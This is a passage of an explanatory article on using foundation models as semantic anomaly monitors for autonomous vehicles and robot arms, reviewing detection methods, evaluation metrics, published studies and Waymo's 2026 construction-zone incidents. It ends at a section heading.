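# Using one foundation model to detect semantically unusual situations for another model

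## What a semantic monitor is meant to catch

A semantic monitor is an AI model that watches another automated system, such as a self-driving car, a robot arm or a chatbot, and raises an alarm when the situation is strange in meaning and not only in appearance. The monitor is usually a foundation model, which is a large model pretrained on broad data, often text and images from the internet, and then used for many tasks. Alarms for machine-learning systems predate foundation models, and most of the older ones measure how far a new input lies from the training data or how uncertain the system's output is. Interest in semantic monitors grew out of failures that had little to do with either measure.

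In June 2021, the owner of a Tesla Model 3 posted video of one such failure. As the car travelled at over 80 miles per hour on the highway using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, its display showed an endless stream of traffic lights that seemed to fly toward it. A second video showed that the car was following a truck carrying deactivated traffic lights. According to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, the car never seemed to brake for them. A car that obeyed every light it detected would have fared worse. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) recreated the scene in a driving simulator, where they also staged billboards that showed stop signs, and gave the simulated car a planner that followed signs and signals. In every staged case, the car stopped somewhere unsafe, such as the middle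 of an intersection or a freeway.

No single part of that car was clearly broken. The detector correctly identified the objects on the truck as traffic lights, and stopping at a red light is the right rule. But the car's software did not account for the fact that lights being transported don't control traffic. Its training data would not have taught it this, since common driving datasets do not distinguish working lights from lights that a driver should ignore.

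Elhafsi and colleagues call such a case a semantic anomaly, meaning a situation made unusual by what its parts mean together, though each part may be familiar. More recent work sometimes uses the term differently. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, define semantic anomalies as context-dependent hazards that pixel-level detectors cannot reason about. This makes the detectors' failure part of the definition. Under Elhafsi and colleagues' 2023 definition, how many semantic anomalies these detectors miss is still an open question that experiments can settle.

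The monitor is the model that watches another system, called the monitored system, and raises alarms. Nominal data are recorded situations in which the monitored system is known to work. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes them as the overwhelmingly mundane operating records of a mature system. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data a model was trained or calibrated on.

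### How statistical detectors work

A statistical detector gives each observation a single number, an anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Designers use this approach because they have plenty of nominal data but almost no anomalies, too few to train an ordinary classifier. Four kinds of score are common.

Model uncertainty takes the least computation to measure. An image classifier assigns a probability to each label it knows, and the detector uses the largest, called the maximum softmax probability. A low maximum suggests a strange input. Another version takes more computation because it trains several copies of the network, called an ensemble, and measures how much they disagree. The weakness of both methods is that the probabilities only compare known labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025)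 describes a network trained only to tell trucks from cars, which may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that separate the two. The paper also reports tests of 14 image classifiers, with thresholds on their uncertainty scores set to accept 95% of ordinary images. On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution images.

Mahalanobis distance looks inside the network instead. The last layers of a classifier represent each input as an embedding, a vector placed so that similar inputs lie close together. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the average embedding μ_c of each class c in the training data and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how embeddings spread around those averages. The score of a new input x with embedding f(x)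 is its squared distance to the nearest class:

$$D(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to distance in directions where the training data vary little. In one test, with a network trained on small photographs of 100 kinds of object, the method caught 90.9% of images from a different dataset, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. Both wrongly rejected 5% of ordinary images. The method does badly when training did not require the network to learn the features that distinguish familiar inputs from new ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' embeddings overlapped heavily with the cats', and the distance score did barely better than chance.

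Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The mobile-robot detector in *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022) takes a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which is 12,288 numbers, compresses it to 128 and expands it again. It was trained only on normal frames, so it should rebuild familiar views well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the copy. When Elhafsi and colleagues put a misleading object on a robot arm's table, such as a spatula with a square purple head among purple blocks, an autoencoder flagged 51% of the scenes. It also flagged 24% of the scenes in which the extra object resembled nothing relevant.

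Perplexity is the usual score for text. A language model reads a passage of T tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a probability given the ones before it:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. High perplexity mostly marks text that differs from the training text in style. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared how well perplexity and a classifier's confidence detect unfamiliar text, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. With film reviews as the familiar data and reviews of local businesses as the unfamiliar data, perplexity scored 98.7 and confidence 57.5. When both sets were news stories from the same outlet and differed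 only in subject, perplexity fell to 60.2 and confidence rose to 78.9. Repetitive text could also get low perplexity even when it was unfamiliar, because repetition is easy to predict.

### Why the truck gets through

The truckload of traffic lights can pass all four checks. The classifier correctly labels the traffic lights with high confidence. The embedding of a highway with a truck and some lights may well be close to thousands of nominal embeddings. An autoencoder has reconstructed trucks, lights and asphalt many times. A written description of the scene consists of ordinary words, and one improbable phrase in a long passage barely changes the average over all its tokens. None of these scores measures the relation that makes the scene unusual, lights *on* a truck, or what that relation implies for a driver. In a thought experiment, Elhafsi and colleagues argue that even a perception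 model with perfect estimates of its own uncertainty could detect the stop sign on a billboard and flag nothing as OOD.

Semantic anomalies can get past an uncertainty detector or a Mahalanobis detector, but they don't always, because an unusual combination often produces unusual pixels too. In the simulated drives, each detector missed more than half of the semantic anomalies but not all of them.

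Better statistical detectors might narrow the gap, but Li and colleagues doubt that they would close it. On a hard test, even the largest network they tried, pretrained on internet-scale image data, left more than 5% error that no score computed from its features could remove. They also tried adding an "anything else" class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice. These tests bear on the truck only indirectly, because they use new kinds of object, which researchers call a semantic shift and which is easy to confuse with a semantic anomaly. If anything, the truck should be harder to detect, since a new object at least differs from the old ones. The argument for using a foundation model as the monitor is that its pretraining covers what traffic lights are for,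 which even a large amount of nominal driving data may not.

### Unusual, dangerous or failing

Papers on monitoring often conflate three questions: whether a situation is unlike past data, whether it is dangerous for the task, and whether the system is now failing.

Sinha and colleagues' 2024 paper contains a scene that shows how novelty, danger and failure differ. A delivery drone approaches a landing zone covered in burning debris. The scene is unlike anything in the drone's records, and landing there would be dangerous. But the drone is working normally by every measure its controller tracks. Its position is known, it is on course, and it can land exactly where it was told to. A monitor that detects only signs of failure would not raise an alarm until the drone was in the flames. If autumn leaves had covered the ground instead, the scene might have been just as new but harmless, and a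 monitor that detects only novelty would have diverted the drone unnecessarily.

Novelty and error also differ in image classification. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and argue that a monitor should flag whatever falls outside that scope. Novelty is a poor proxy for this because a model may handle unfamiliar inputs correctly. One classifier in their paper scored 93.7% on normal images and 80.4% after a marked change in brightness, so flagging every altered image would mostly discard correct answers. A model may also get familiar inputs wrong, and a novelty detector would not flag those. Some errors also matter more than others. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out that a drone that overlooks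 a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed is less likely to crash than one that overlooks a nearby tree.

Whether a system is failing depends on both the situation and how the system acts. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore apply the label "anomaly" to a scene and an action together. For example, a car should drive past a picture of a stop sign on a billboard but brake for a charged fire hose across the lane. A monitor that sees only the scene can warn of a hazard, but it cannot tell whether the car has responded properly. Two monitors with the same reported accuracy may be detecting different things, so a reader has to check what counted as a positive case before comparing them.

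### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 driving scenes, of which 50 contain a real anomaly and 950 are harmless. The invented counts below show its results at three alarm thresholds.

| Threshold | Anomalies flagged (of 50) | Harmless scenes flagged (of 950) | Recall | Miss rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
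| Middle | 40 | 95 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Low | 48 | 380 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of real anomalies that the monitor flags, which is 40 of 50 at the middle threshold. The miss rate is one minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of harmless scenes that the monitor flags, here 95 of 950. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, and balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. Balanced accuracy is more informative than plain accuracy when anomalies are rare. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 95% of these scenes, compared with 89.5% at the middle threshold, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as random guessing. When anomalies are rare, even a modest false positive rate can also make most alarms false. At the middle threshold, the monitor raises 135 alarms, and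 fewer than a third of them are for real anomalies.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Joining the three points in the table with straight lines, and extending them to the corners where the monitor flags nothing and everything, gives an area of about 0.91. AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless scene, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But a deployed monitor runs at one threshold, and Sinha and colleagues (2024) warn that such general measures may not reflect a detector's effect on the whole robot.

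The results also depend on how detections are counted. In their driving tests, Elhafsi and colleagues counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view, but they counted false positives separately at every time step, twice a second. The monitor had several chances to catch each anomaly, so its recall would probably have been lower if they had scored it frame by frame.

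How much protection a monitor adds depends on the system it monitors, so none of these figures is enough to measure it. A monitor that catches 40 of 50 anomalies, a recall of 0.80, adds little protection if the system would have handled those 40 safely and mishandles the other ten. A useful monitor has to catch the cases the system gets wrong. A pretrained monitor's broad knowledge may help it do this, but if the system learned from much the same data, their errors may be correlated.

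## Asking a language model what is wrong with a driving scene

In 2023, Elhafsi and colleagues ran the first test of a language model as a semantic monitor. They used text-davinci-003, a text-only OpenAI model that newer models have long since replaced, so its scores are a poor guide to what a current model can do. But later monitors use much of the same design, and the difficulties in measuring how well it works remain.

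### From camera image to verdict

Twice a second, the monitor passes a single image from the car's forward camera to OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary object detector, which looks for the objects described in a list of phrases. Elhafsi and colleagues wrote the list by pairing objects, from types of vehicle to scenery, with places they might be, such as "near the road" or "on the bridge". The phrases that match the image become a plain-text description of the scene.

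A program then pastes this description into a fixed prompt. The prompt gives the language model the role of a fault monitor that looks for anything that could make the car act unsafely, act unpredictably or break traffic rules. Next comes a worked example, a scene with a cyclist on the sidewalk, a car on the road and a pedestrian carrying a bright green balloon. For each object, the example answers four questions:

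1. Is this common to see while driving?
2. Can it influence the vehicle's behaviour?
3. Can the vehicle drive safely in its presence?
4. Can it cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres?

The example labels the cyclist and the car as normal. It labels the balloon as an anomaly because the self-driving car might mistake it for a green light and drive on when it should stop. The language model then follows the same pattern for the real scene, answering the questions for each object before it classifies the whole scene as normal or anomalous. Researchers call the use of worked examples few-shot prompting and the written-out steps chain-of-thought reasoning.

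This process does not involve the car's planner or its neural networks, so a designer can adapt the monitor to a different machine by rewriting the prompt, without collecting nominal data or examples of failure. However, the language model has to guess which situations this particular car handles poorly.

The design also makes the test easier than recognizing an unforeseen hazard. OWL-ViT can report a stop sign on a billboard only if someone has put billboards in the vocabulary. The balloon, the billboard and the truckload of lights are also all things that a car could mistake for a traffic signal. Elhafsi and colleagues found that the model's explanations often stayed close to the examples in the prompt. Without examples, its answers were more inventive but less relevant and less reliable.

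### The simulated drives

For the driving test, Elhafsi and colleagues built 69 drives by hand in CARLA, an open simulator for self-driving cars. Twenty had only ordinary stop signs or traffic lights. In 16, the car passed a billboard or poster that showed a stop sign, and in 18 it met a truck carrying a traffic light. In the other 15, an airplane, boat, elephant, robot or train appeared in the next lane. The drives produced 50 stretches of time with an anomaly in view and 1,585 single observations without one.

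Two statistical detectors monitored the same drives. One, SCOD, estimated how uncertain an object detector's predictions were, given its training data. The other scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance from the ordinary drives. The table gives recall for each kind of anomaly and the false positive rate over all 1,585 harmless observations.

| Monitor | Stop signs on billboards (16) | Traffic lights on trucks (19) | Strange objects (15) | All anomalies (50) | False positive rate |
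|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| SCOD | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Language model with perfect descriptions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The language model caught 46 of the 50 anomalies, compared with 15 for SCOD and 24 for Mahalanobis distance. But it also flagged 46% of observations in drives where ordinary traffic lights were the only notable feature, and these made up about two-thirds of its false alarms.

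Many of the mistakes began with OWL-ViT, which was trained on real photographs and sometimes misread the simulator's graphics. It often reported objects as "on a billboard" when the scene had no billboard. When Elhafsi and colleagues replaced its output with correct descriptions, the language model caught every anomaly and its false positive rate fell to 0.08 (last row of the table).

A correct description, however, already gives the monitor much of what it needs to detect an anomaly. The phrase "truck carrying a traffic light" contains the relation that makes the scene odd, so the language model only has to recognise that the relation matters to a driver. Harmless wording could also mislead the model. Given "a house on the sidewalk", it interpreted the house as standing on the pavement and blocking the way. In another scene, it dismissed a stop sign on a billboard because the car "should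 be able to recognize and obey stop signs". When the researchers changed the order of the objects in that description, the model answered correctly.

### How fair was the comparison?

The gap between the language model and the statistical detectors is large, but the way of counting exaggerates every recall figure in the table, since each monitor had several chances to catch an anomaly. Suppose that a monitor raises alarms at random on 22% of observations. If an anomaly stays in view for *n* observations, the chance of at least one alarm is

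$$1-(1-0.22)^n$$

For an anomaly in view for five seconds, *n* is 10 and the result is 0.92, the same as the language model's recall.

Luck of this kind can't explain the whole result, because the Mahalanobis detector had the same chance to benefit from it. Its overall false positive rate was almost identical, at 0.21, but it still missed more than half of the anomalies. In the drives with a staged anomaly, it flagged 37% of the observations in which the anomaly was out of view, while the language model flagged only 12%. So the language model's advantage over this detector looks real.

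The comparison with SCOD is harder to interpret. Elhafsi and colleagues set the thresholds of both statistical detectors to flag 5% of observations in the ordinary drives, but they did not tune the language model. SCOD's false positive rate was about a third of the language model's. A looser threshold would have let SCOD catch more anomalies, but the test does not show how many.

The staged scenes also differed in how strange they looked. The truck in the simulator was a Tesla Cybertruck, which the car's object detector often failed to find. This gave SCOD, an uncertainty detector, a signal to detect, and 12 of its 15 catches were trucks. The elephants, boats and airplanes looked like cartoons, which probably helped the Mahalanobis detector. The billboards test meaning most directly, because a picture of a stop sign looks much like a stop sign. The language model caught 15 of the 16 billboard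 scenes, the Mahalanobis detector five and SCOD two. This is the best evidence in the study that a pretrained model catches something that statistical detectors miss, but it comes from 16 scenes of a single type.

### The errors that SCOD caught

Elhafsi and colleagues then used only the ordinary drives to check whether each monitor raised an alarm when the car's object detector made a mistake, such as drawing a box in the wrong place or mislabelling an object. They loosened the thresholds of the statistical detectors to give false positive rates of roughly 50%.

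SCOD caught 80% of these errors and the language model caught 9%, with similar false positive rates of 46% and 42%. A monitor that raised alarms at random would flag errors and correct detections equally often, so the language model did worse than chance. So did the Mahalanobis detector, which flagged 39% of the errors and 55% of the correct detections, although Elhafsi and colleagues say it has some ability to detect these errors.

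The language model failed because it was given a list of objects from a different detector, not the image or the boxes that the car's detector had drawn on it. It therefore could not detect that a box was wrong. These results support Elhafsi and colleagues' conclusion that semantic monitors and statistical detectors complement each other. But a car that ran both would get false alarms from both, and at rates of over 40% each it could hardly respond to them all.

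### Blocks, bowls and unexplained failures

In the driving tests, the car followed hand-written rules, and an observer could work out why it stopped. A second set of tests used CLIPort, a robot-arm policy trained to imitate demonstrations. In a simulator, the arm had to put blocks of one colour into bowls of another. Elhafsi and colleagues ran 250 trials with nothing else on the table, 250 with an extra object that resembled neither the blocks nor the bowls, and 250 with a semantic distractor, an extra object that looked confusingly like a block or bowl. For example, a chocolate bar in a yellow wrapper might be mistaken for a yellow block.

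The language model again worked from a written description, this time taken directly from the simulator. The prompt instructed it to compare each object's shape and colour with those of the blocks and bowls, and to flag any similarity "just in case". It flagged 86% of the semantic distractors and 16% of the neutral objects, while the autoencoder flagged 51% and 24%. Some of its misses came from taking words too literally. For example, it did not flag a light brown fedora next to an orange bowl because light brown and orange are different colours, although the two looked alike.

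People assigned these labels by judging which objects ought to confuse a robot. The flags were almost useless for predicting whether the robot arm actually failed. The table pools the trials with neutral and semantic distractors, and the arm failed in exactly half of them.

| Source of the flag | Failed trials flagged (of 250) | Successful trials flagged (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 136 (54%) | 114 (46%) |
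| Language model | 130 (52%) | 125 (50%) |
| Autoencoder | 103 (41%) | 84 (34%) |

The language model flagged successes nearly as often as failures. With semantic distractors alone, it flagged 90% of the successes and 83% of the failures. The autoencoder separated the two outcomes slightly better, although it was much worse at finding confusing objects.

The main reason is that the robot itself was unreliable. The arm failed in about 30% of trials even when the table held no extra object, and it sometimes reached repeatedly for empty parts of the workspace. A neutral object raised the failure rate to 46% and a semantic distractor raised it to 54%, so an object's confusing appearance made only a modest difference. Even the human labels, which sorted the objects perfectly by definition, predicted failure poorly. A better language model could agree more closely with the people but would have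 the same limit, unless it also had information about what this particular policy tends to get wrong.

### Showing the model the picture

Most later monitors skip the written list of objects. They use a vision-language model (VLM), a foundation model that takes images or video together with text, so they don't depend on a separate detector having the right phrase in its vocabulary. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) tested such monitors in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, using real road images from CODA, a collection of unusual driving scenes.

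They first tried simply showing a VLM the image and asking whether the traffic scene was anomalous, yes or no. Of the 32 models they tested, several that were among the strongest of 2025 missed a large share of the anomalies. GPT-5 caught 77% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70%, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 38%, though 95% of Claude's alarms were correct. Newer models have since replaced all three. The question doesn't specify how unusual a scene must be to count as anomalous, so some of the spread may come from models using different thresholds.

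Their own method, SAVANT, splits the question into five queries. In the first four, the VLM describes one layer of the scene at a time: the street, the infrastructure (signs, signals and barriers), the movable objects, and the environment (weather and light). In the fifth, the VLM gets the image again along with the four descriptions, looks for things that don't fit within each layer or between layers, and gives a verdict. Brusnicki and colleagues tested each part of this method separately with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The false positive rates in the table follow from the other two figures, because half of the test images were anomalous.

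| What the model received | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and plain yes-or-no question | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Image and one question that lists the four layers | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Four written descriptions without the image | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Image and four written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| The same, with automatically tuned prompts | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

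Listing the layers in a single question gave the highest recall, but it more than doubled the false positive rate. Much of that gain came from flagging more scenes overall. The full method did better, catching 28 more anomalies per hundred than the plain question, with about four more false alarms per hundred harmless scenes. The benefit depended on having a capable model. With a version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL that has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), accuracy rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and with the 3-billion-parameter version it fell from 0.50 to 0.45.

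Brusnicki and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on labelled driving images. It then reached a recall of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.94 with a single query, better than Gemini with the full method.

These scores are less certain because Gemini 2.0 Flash first drafted the descriptions and verdicts used as labels. Two people reviewed and corrected 5,078 of them. The test set of 1,020 images came from that group, and the rest were used to fine-tune the smaller model. If the reviewers sometimes missed a plausible error, Gemini would be marked correct for repeating it, and so would a model trained on Gemini's labels. Human correction must have removed some of these errors, but the published scores don't show how many remain.

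SAVANT also compares VLMs only with one another, so it doesn't show whether they beat statistical detectors. Its anomalies include bad weather and poor lighting, which a statistical detector might well flag without interpreting the scene. Still, the gain from structured prompting suggests that testing a model with a plain question can badly underestimate what it can detect.

### Judging what the car does

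The monitor that Adejumo and colleagues published in November 2026 uses video because it evaluates the car's action together with the scene. First, a VLM processes 2.5 seconds of footage, ending 2.5 seconds before the end of the clip, and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait, without access to what the car eventually did. The VLM then receives a short written description of how the car moved and applies a fixed rule to decide whether this matches the prediction. For instance, if the scene calls for a stop, only stopping or waiting counts as a match.

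In one clip, a stop sign appears on a billboard above a highway. The VLM first answers that the car should continue because the sign is only a picture. According to the description of its motion, the car instead brakes from about 45 miles per hour to a standstill, so the monitor reports an anomaly.

Adejumo and colleagues tested the monitor on 235 clips from 15 families of scenario, all generated by Nvidia's video model Cosmos 3. They compared the monitor with the same VLM judging each video in one step.

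| Monitor | Recall | Specificity | Missed anomalies (of 110) | False alarms (of 125 normal clips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, video only | 0.536 | 0.928 | 51 | 9 |
| Two stages | 0.773 | 0.880 | 25 | 15 |

The two-stage monitor halved the number of missed anomalies but produced six more false alarms. The comparison does not show which change was responsible, because the two-stage version added information about the car's motion, a matching rule and a different reasoning process all at once. When the first-stage prediction was sound, the second stage made 180 of 181 comparisons correctly. Almost all the remaining errors came from judging what the scene required.

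Most of those errors were of the more dangerous kind. In a variant of the test that used hand-marked decision times, the monitor caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, such as a picture, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard, such as a charged fire hose across the lane. The prompt told the model to distinguish physical hazards from depictions of them, which may have helped more with billboards than with fire hoses. Adejumo and colleagues chose that instruction from more than 30 wordings by testing them on the same 235 clips, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

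Fine-tuning made their model better at detecting the kinds of anomaly it was trained on and worse at detecting others. Its accuracy was 0.821 without fine-tuning. This rose to 0.936 when they trained the model on some clips and tested it on other clips of the same scenarios, but fell to 0.736 when they held out whole groups of scenarios. SAVANT's fine-tuned model scored 0.94 on images from the same collection as its training data, and its score may also fall on new kinds of hazard.

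Because all the footage was artificial, the results don't measure performance on real roads. The monitor also took a median of 47 seconds per clip, so in its present form it can only review driving after the fact.

### Rare scenes on real roads

A VLM can also be built into the car's driving software, as Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has done. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Driving VLM" for rare and complex scenes, which the company trained using Google's Gemini and then fine-tuned on its own driving data. If a vehicle is on fire on the road ahead, for example, the lanes may be physically clear, but the VLM can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. The post gives no figures on how often this works.

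Waymo's Driving VLM helps the car plan its path and does not act as a monitor that checks another model. A separate layer of onboard software verifies the paths that the driving model produces, and a model called the Critic later searches driving logs for poor behaviour. The Critic comes from the same foundation model as the driving model, which is convenient for training but means the Critic may share some of the driving model's blind spots.

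A driving model built on a VLM may recognise a hazard and still fail to avoid it. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted images of pedestrians and parked cars into real driving scenes, directly in the vehicle's path, and compared the routes that six driving models planned with and without the obstacle. All six models, four built on VLMs and two on video generators, reacted weakly. The two Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan. They recognised the inserted pedestrians in that reasoning but mostly failed to avoid them. In the most favourable condition, the better of the two still planned an unsafe route 62% of the time.

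A pedestrian in the road is a common hazard, so this was not a test of semantic anomalies. It does show that a model can detect a hazard and still fail to respond to it, which is a reason to connect an alarm to a fixed action such as braking. Training can also narrow this gap. After brief fine-tuning on edited scenes, one of the six models learned to brake hard, including for kinds of object that were not in the fine-tuning data.

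Waymo's difficulties with freeway construction in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell from outside which part of a system has failed. In April, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven more passed between the cones that marked a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

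A semantic monitor might help a car that does not recognise a construction zone. It would help less if the car recognises the zone but enters it anyway to avoid something else, unless the monitor's alarm could overrule the planner. Waymo addressed both faults by improving recognition and giving construction zones a higher priority. Its whole driverless fleet had the new software by June 29.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways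 After A Series Of Incidents*, and the company then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo said none involved a collision or an injury. By the end of November, it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars over the problem and was keeping them off freeways until it had a final fix. In the statements that the Associated Press quotes, neither Waymo nor the department gives a cause for the November incidents. The explanation from the spring may not apply, because the cars were running different software by then.

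## Comparing a scene with past experience

A scene description alone gives a language model little evidence of what a particular car or robot can handle. The operator usually has better evidence in the system's nominal data, its records of normal operation. In a 2024 system called AESOP, Sinha and colleagues used a foundation model to turn each new scene into an embedding rather than a written answer. A short calculation then measures how far that embedding lies from those of the stored records. AESOP pairs this fast detector with a slower language model that reasons about whatever the detector flags.

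### From stored scenes to a score

Before the robot starts work, the embedding model converts every nominal observation into a vector *e_i*, and the monitor stores these vectors. While the robot runs, the same model converts the current observation into a vector *e_t*, and the monitor looks for the stored vector most like it. The anomaly score is

$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i^\top e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert \, \lVert e_t\rVert}$$

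The fraction is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because of the minus sign, a higher score means a less familiar scene.

The invented example below compares two new scenes with three stored ones. Each embedding has two numbers, whereas real embeddings have hundreds or thousands. Every embedding vector has length one, so the similarity between two scenes is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

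| Stored scene | Embedding | Similarity to a van at a traffic light (0.96, 0.28) | Similarity to a truck carrying traffic lights (−0.28, 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at a traffic light | (1, 0) | 0.96 | −0.28 |
| Truck at a traffic light | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Truck on a highway | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The van's highest similarity is 0.96, so its score is −0.96. The loaded truck scores −0.60. With a threshold of −0.80, the monitor flags only the truck. Only the closest match counts, so a single earlier record of a truck carrying lights could have made this one look familiar. Sinha and colleagues used the five closest matches for most of their results so that the score would depend less on any one record.

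The text version of the detector puts OWL-ViT's object list into a prompt, as Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor did, but the language model embeds the whole prompt instead of answering it. In early trials, embedding an object's name alone did not capture how the object related to the robot and to other objects. The image version embeds the camera image directly with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions.

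### Results on the simulated drives

Sinha and colleagues tested both versions on the CARLA scenes that Elhafsi and colleagues had staged. Mistral is a language model with about 7 billion parameters, MPNet is a smaller one with about 110 million, and GPT-4V is a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

| Monitor | Input | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral embeddings | Corrected object list | 0.95 | 0.05 |
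| MPNet embeddings | Corrected object list | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| CLIP embeddings | Image | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | Object list | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4V with written reasoning | Image | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| SCOD | Image | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Image | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The best monitor in the table is a statistical detector, like the Mahalanobis detector in the last row. Both measure distance from nominal data without reasoning about what they find. The main difference is that the best monitor uses vectors from Mistral, which learned from text in which people describe how objects relate to each other, while the Mahalanobis detector uses vectors from the car's own object detector, which learned to find and label objects. A designer therefore doesn't always have to choose between a pretrained monitor and a statistical one, and can compute a statistical score on a pretrained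 model's features.

Mistral's score depended on corrections that a real car would not have. OWL-ViT often made errors on the simulator's graphics, so Sinha and colleagues corrected its lists for the embedding models by removing false detections and adding any anomaly it had missed. With the uncorrected lists, Mistral's average accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.70, well below GPT-4V's. They justify the correction as a way to simulate a car with reliable object detection. But a corrected list, like Elhafsi and colleagues' perfect descriptions, already includes the odd relation.

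The table does not establish that embeddings beat reasoning, because GPT-4 apparently had to use the uncorrected lists. With perfect descriptions, the older text-davinci-003 caught every anomaly, though the counting was more generous. The GPT models in the table are also several generations old. Brusnicki and colleagues criticise earlier semantic detectors for relying on text and on simplified simulations, and both criticisms apply to Mistral's result.

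### Variety matters more than volume

Sinha and colleagues ran tests without images to find out which records are worth storing. They wrote 1,551 scenarios for a warehouse robot, 840 for a self-driving taxi and 18,400 for an air taxi. Each observation was a short list of concepts, meaning objects or combinations of objects such as "icy helipad".

The detector's accuracy rose roughly in line with the share of nominal concepts in its records. It rose only logarithmically with the number of records, with each doubling adding about the same amount, so thousands more records of the same quiet street would add little. Variety helped most with the air taxi, where some anomalies closely resembled ordinary sights. For example, the detector was better at telling an anomalous "swarming flock of birds" from a harmless "flying bird" when it had also stored other harmless flying things, such as a blimp.

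With 80% of the nominal air-taxi records stored, Mistral embeddings reached an accuracy of 0.94 and MPNet 0.93. GPT-4 reached 0.75 when it answered directly and 0.86 when it wrote out its reasoning. MPNet did much worse on the driving scenes, where its accuracy dropped as the number of objects in view rose. The text-only scenarios never contained more than about three objects.

These tests favoured the embeddings in two ways. First, the scenarios came from fixed lists, so 80% of the records were enough to cover almost every harmless concept that could appear, whereas new ones keep appearing on real roads. Second, an anomaly was defined as something outside the robot's normal experience. The embedding detector had records of that experience, while GPT-4 had to infer what it included. Sinha and colleagues say that the records would not fit in GPT-4's context window, the amount of text a model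 can read at once. A fairer test would at least give the language model a list of the familiar concepts.

### When an unfamiliar street looks like a hazard

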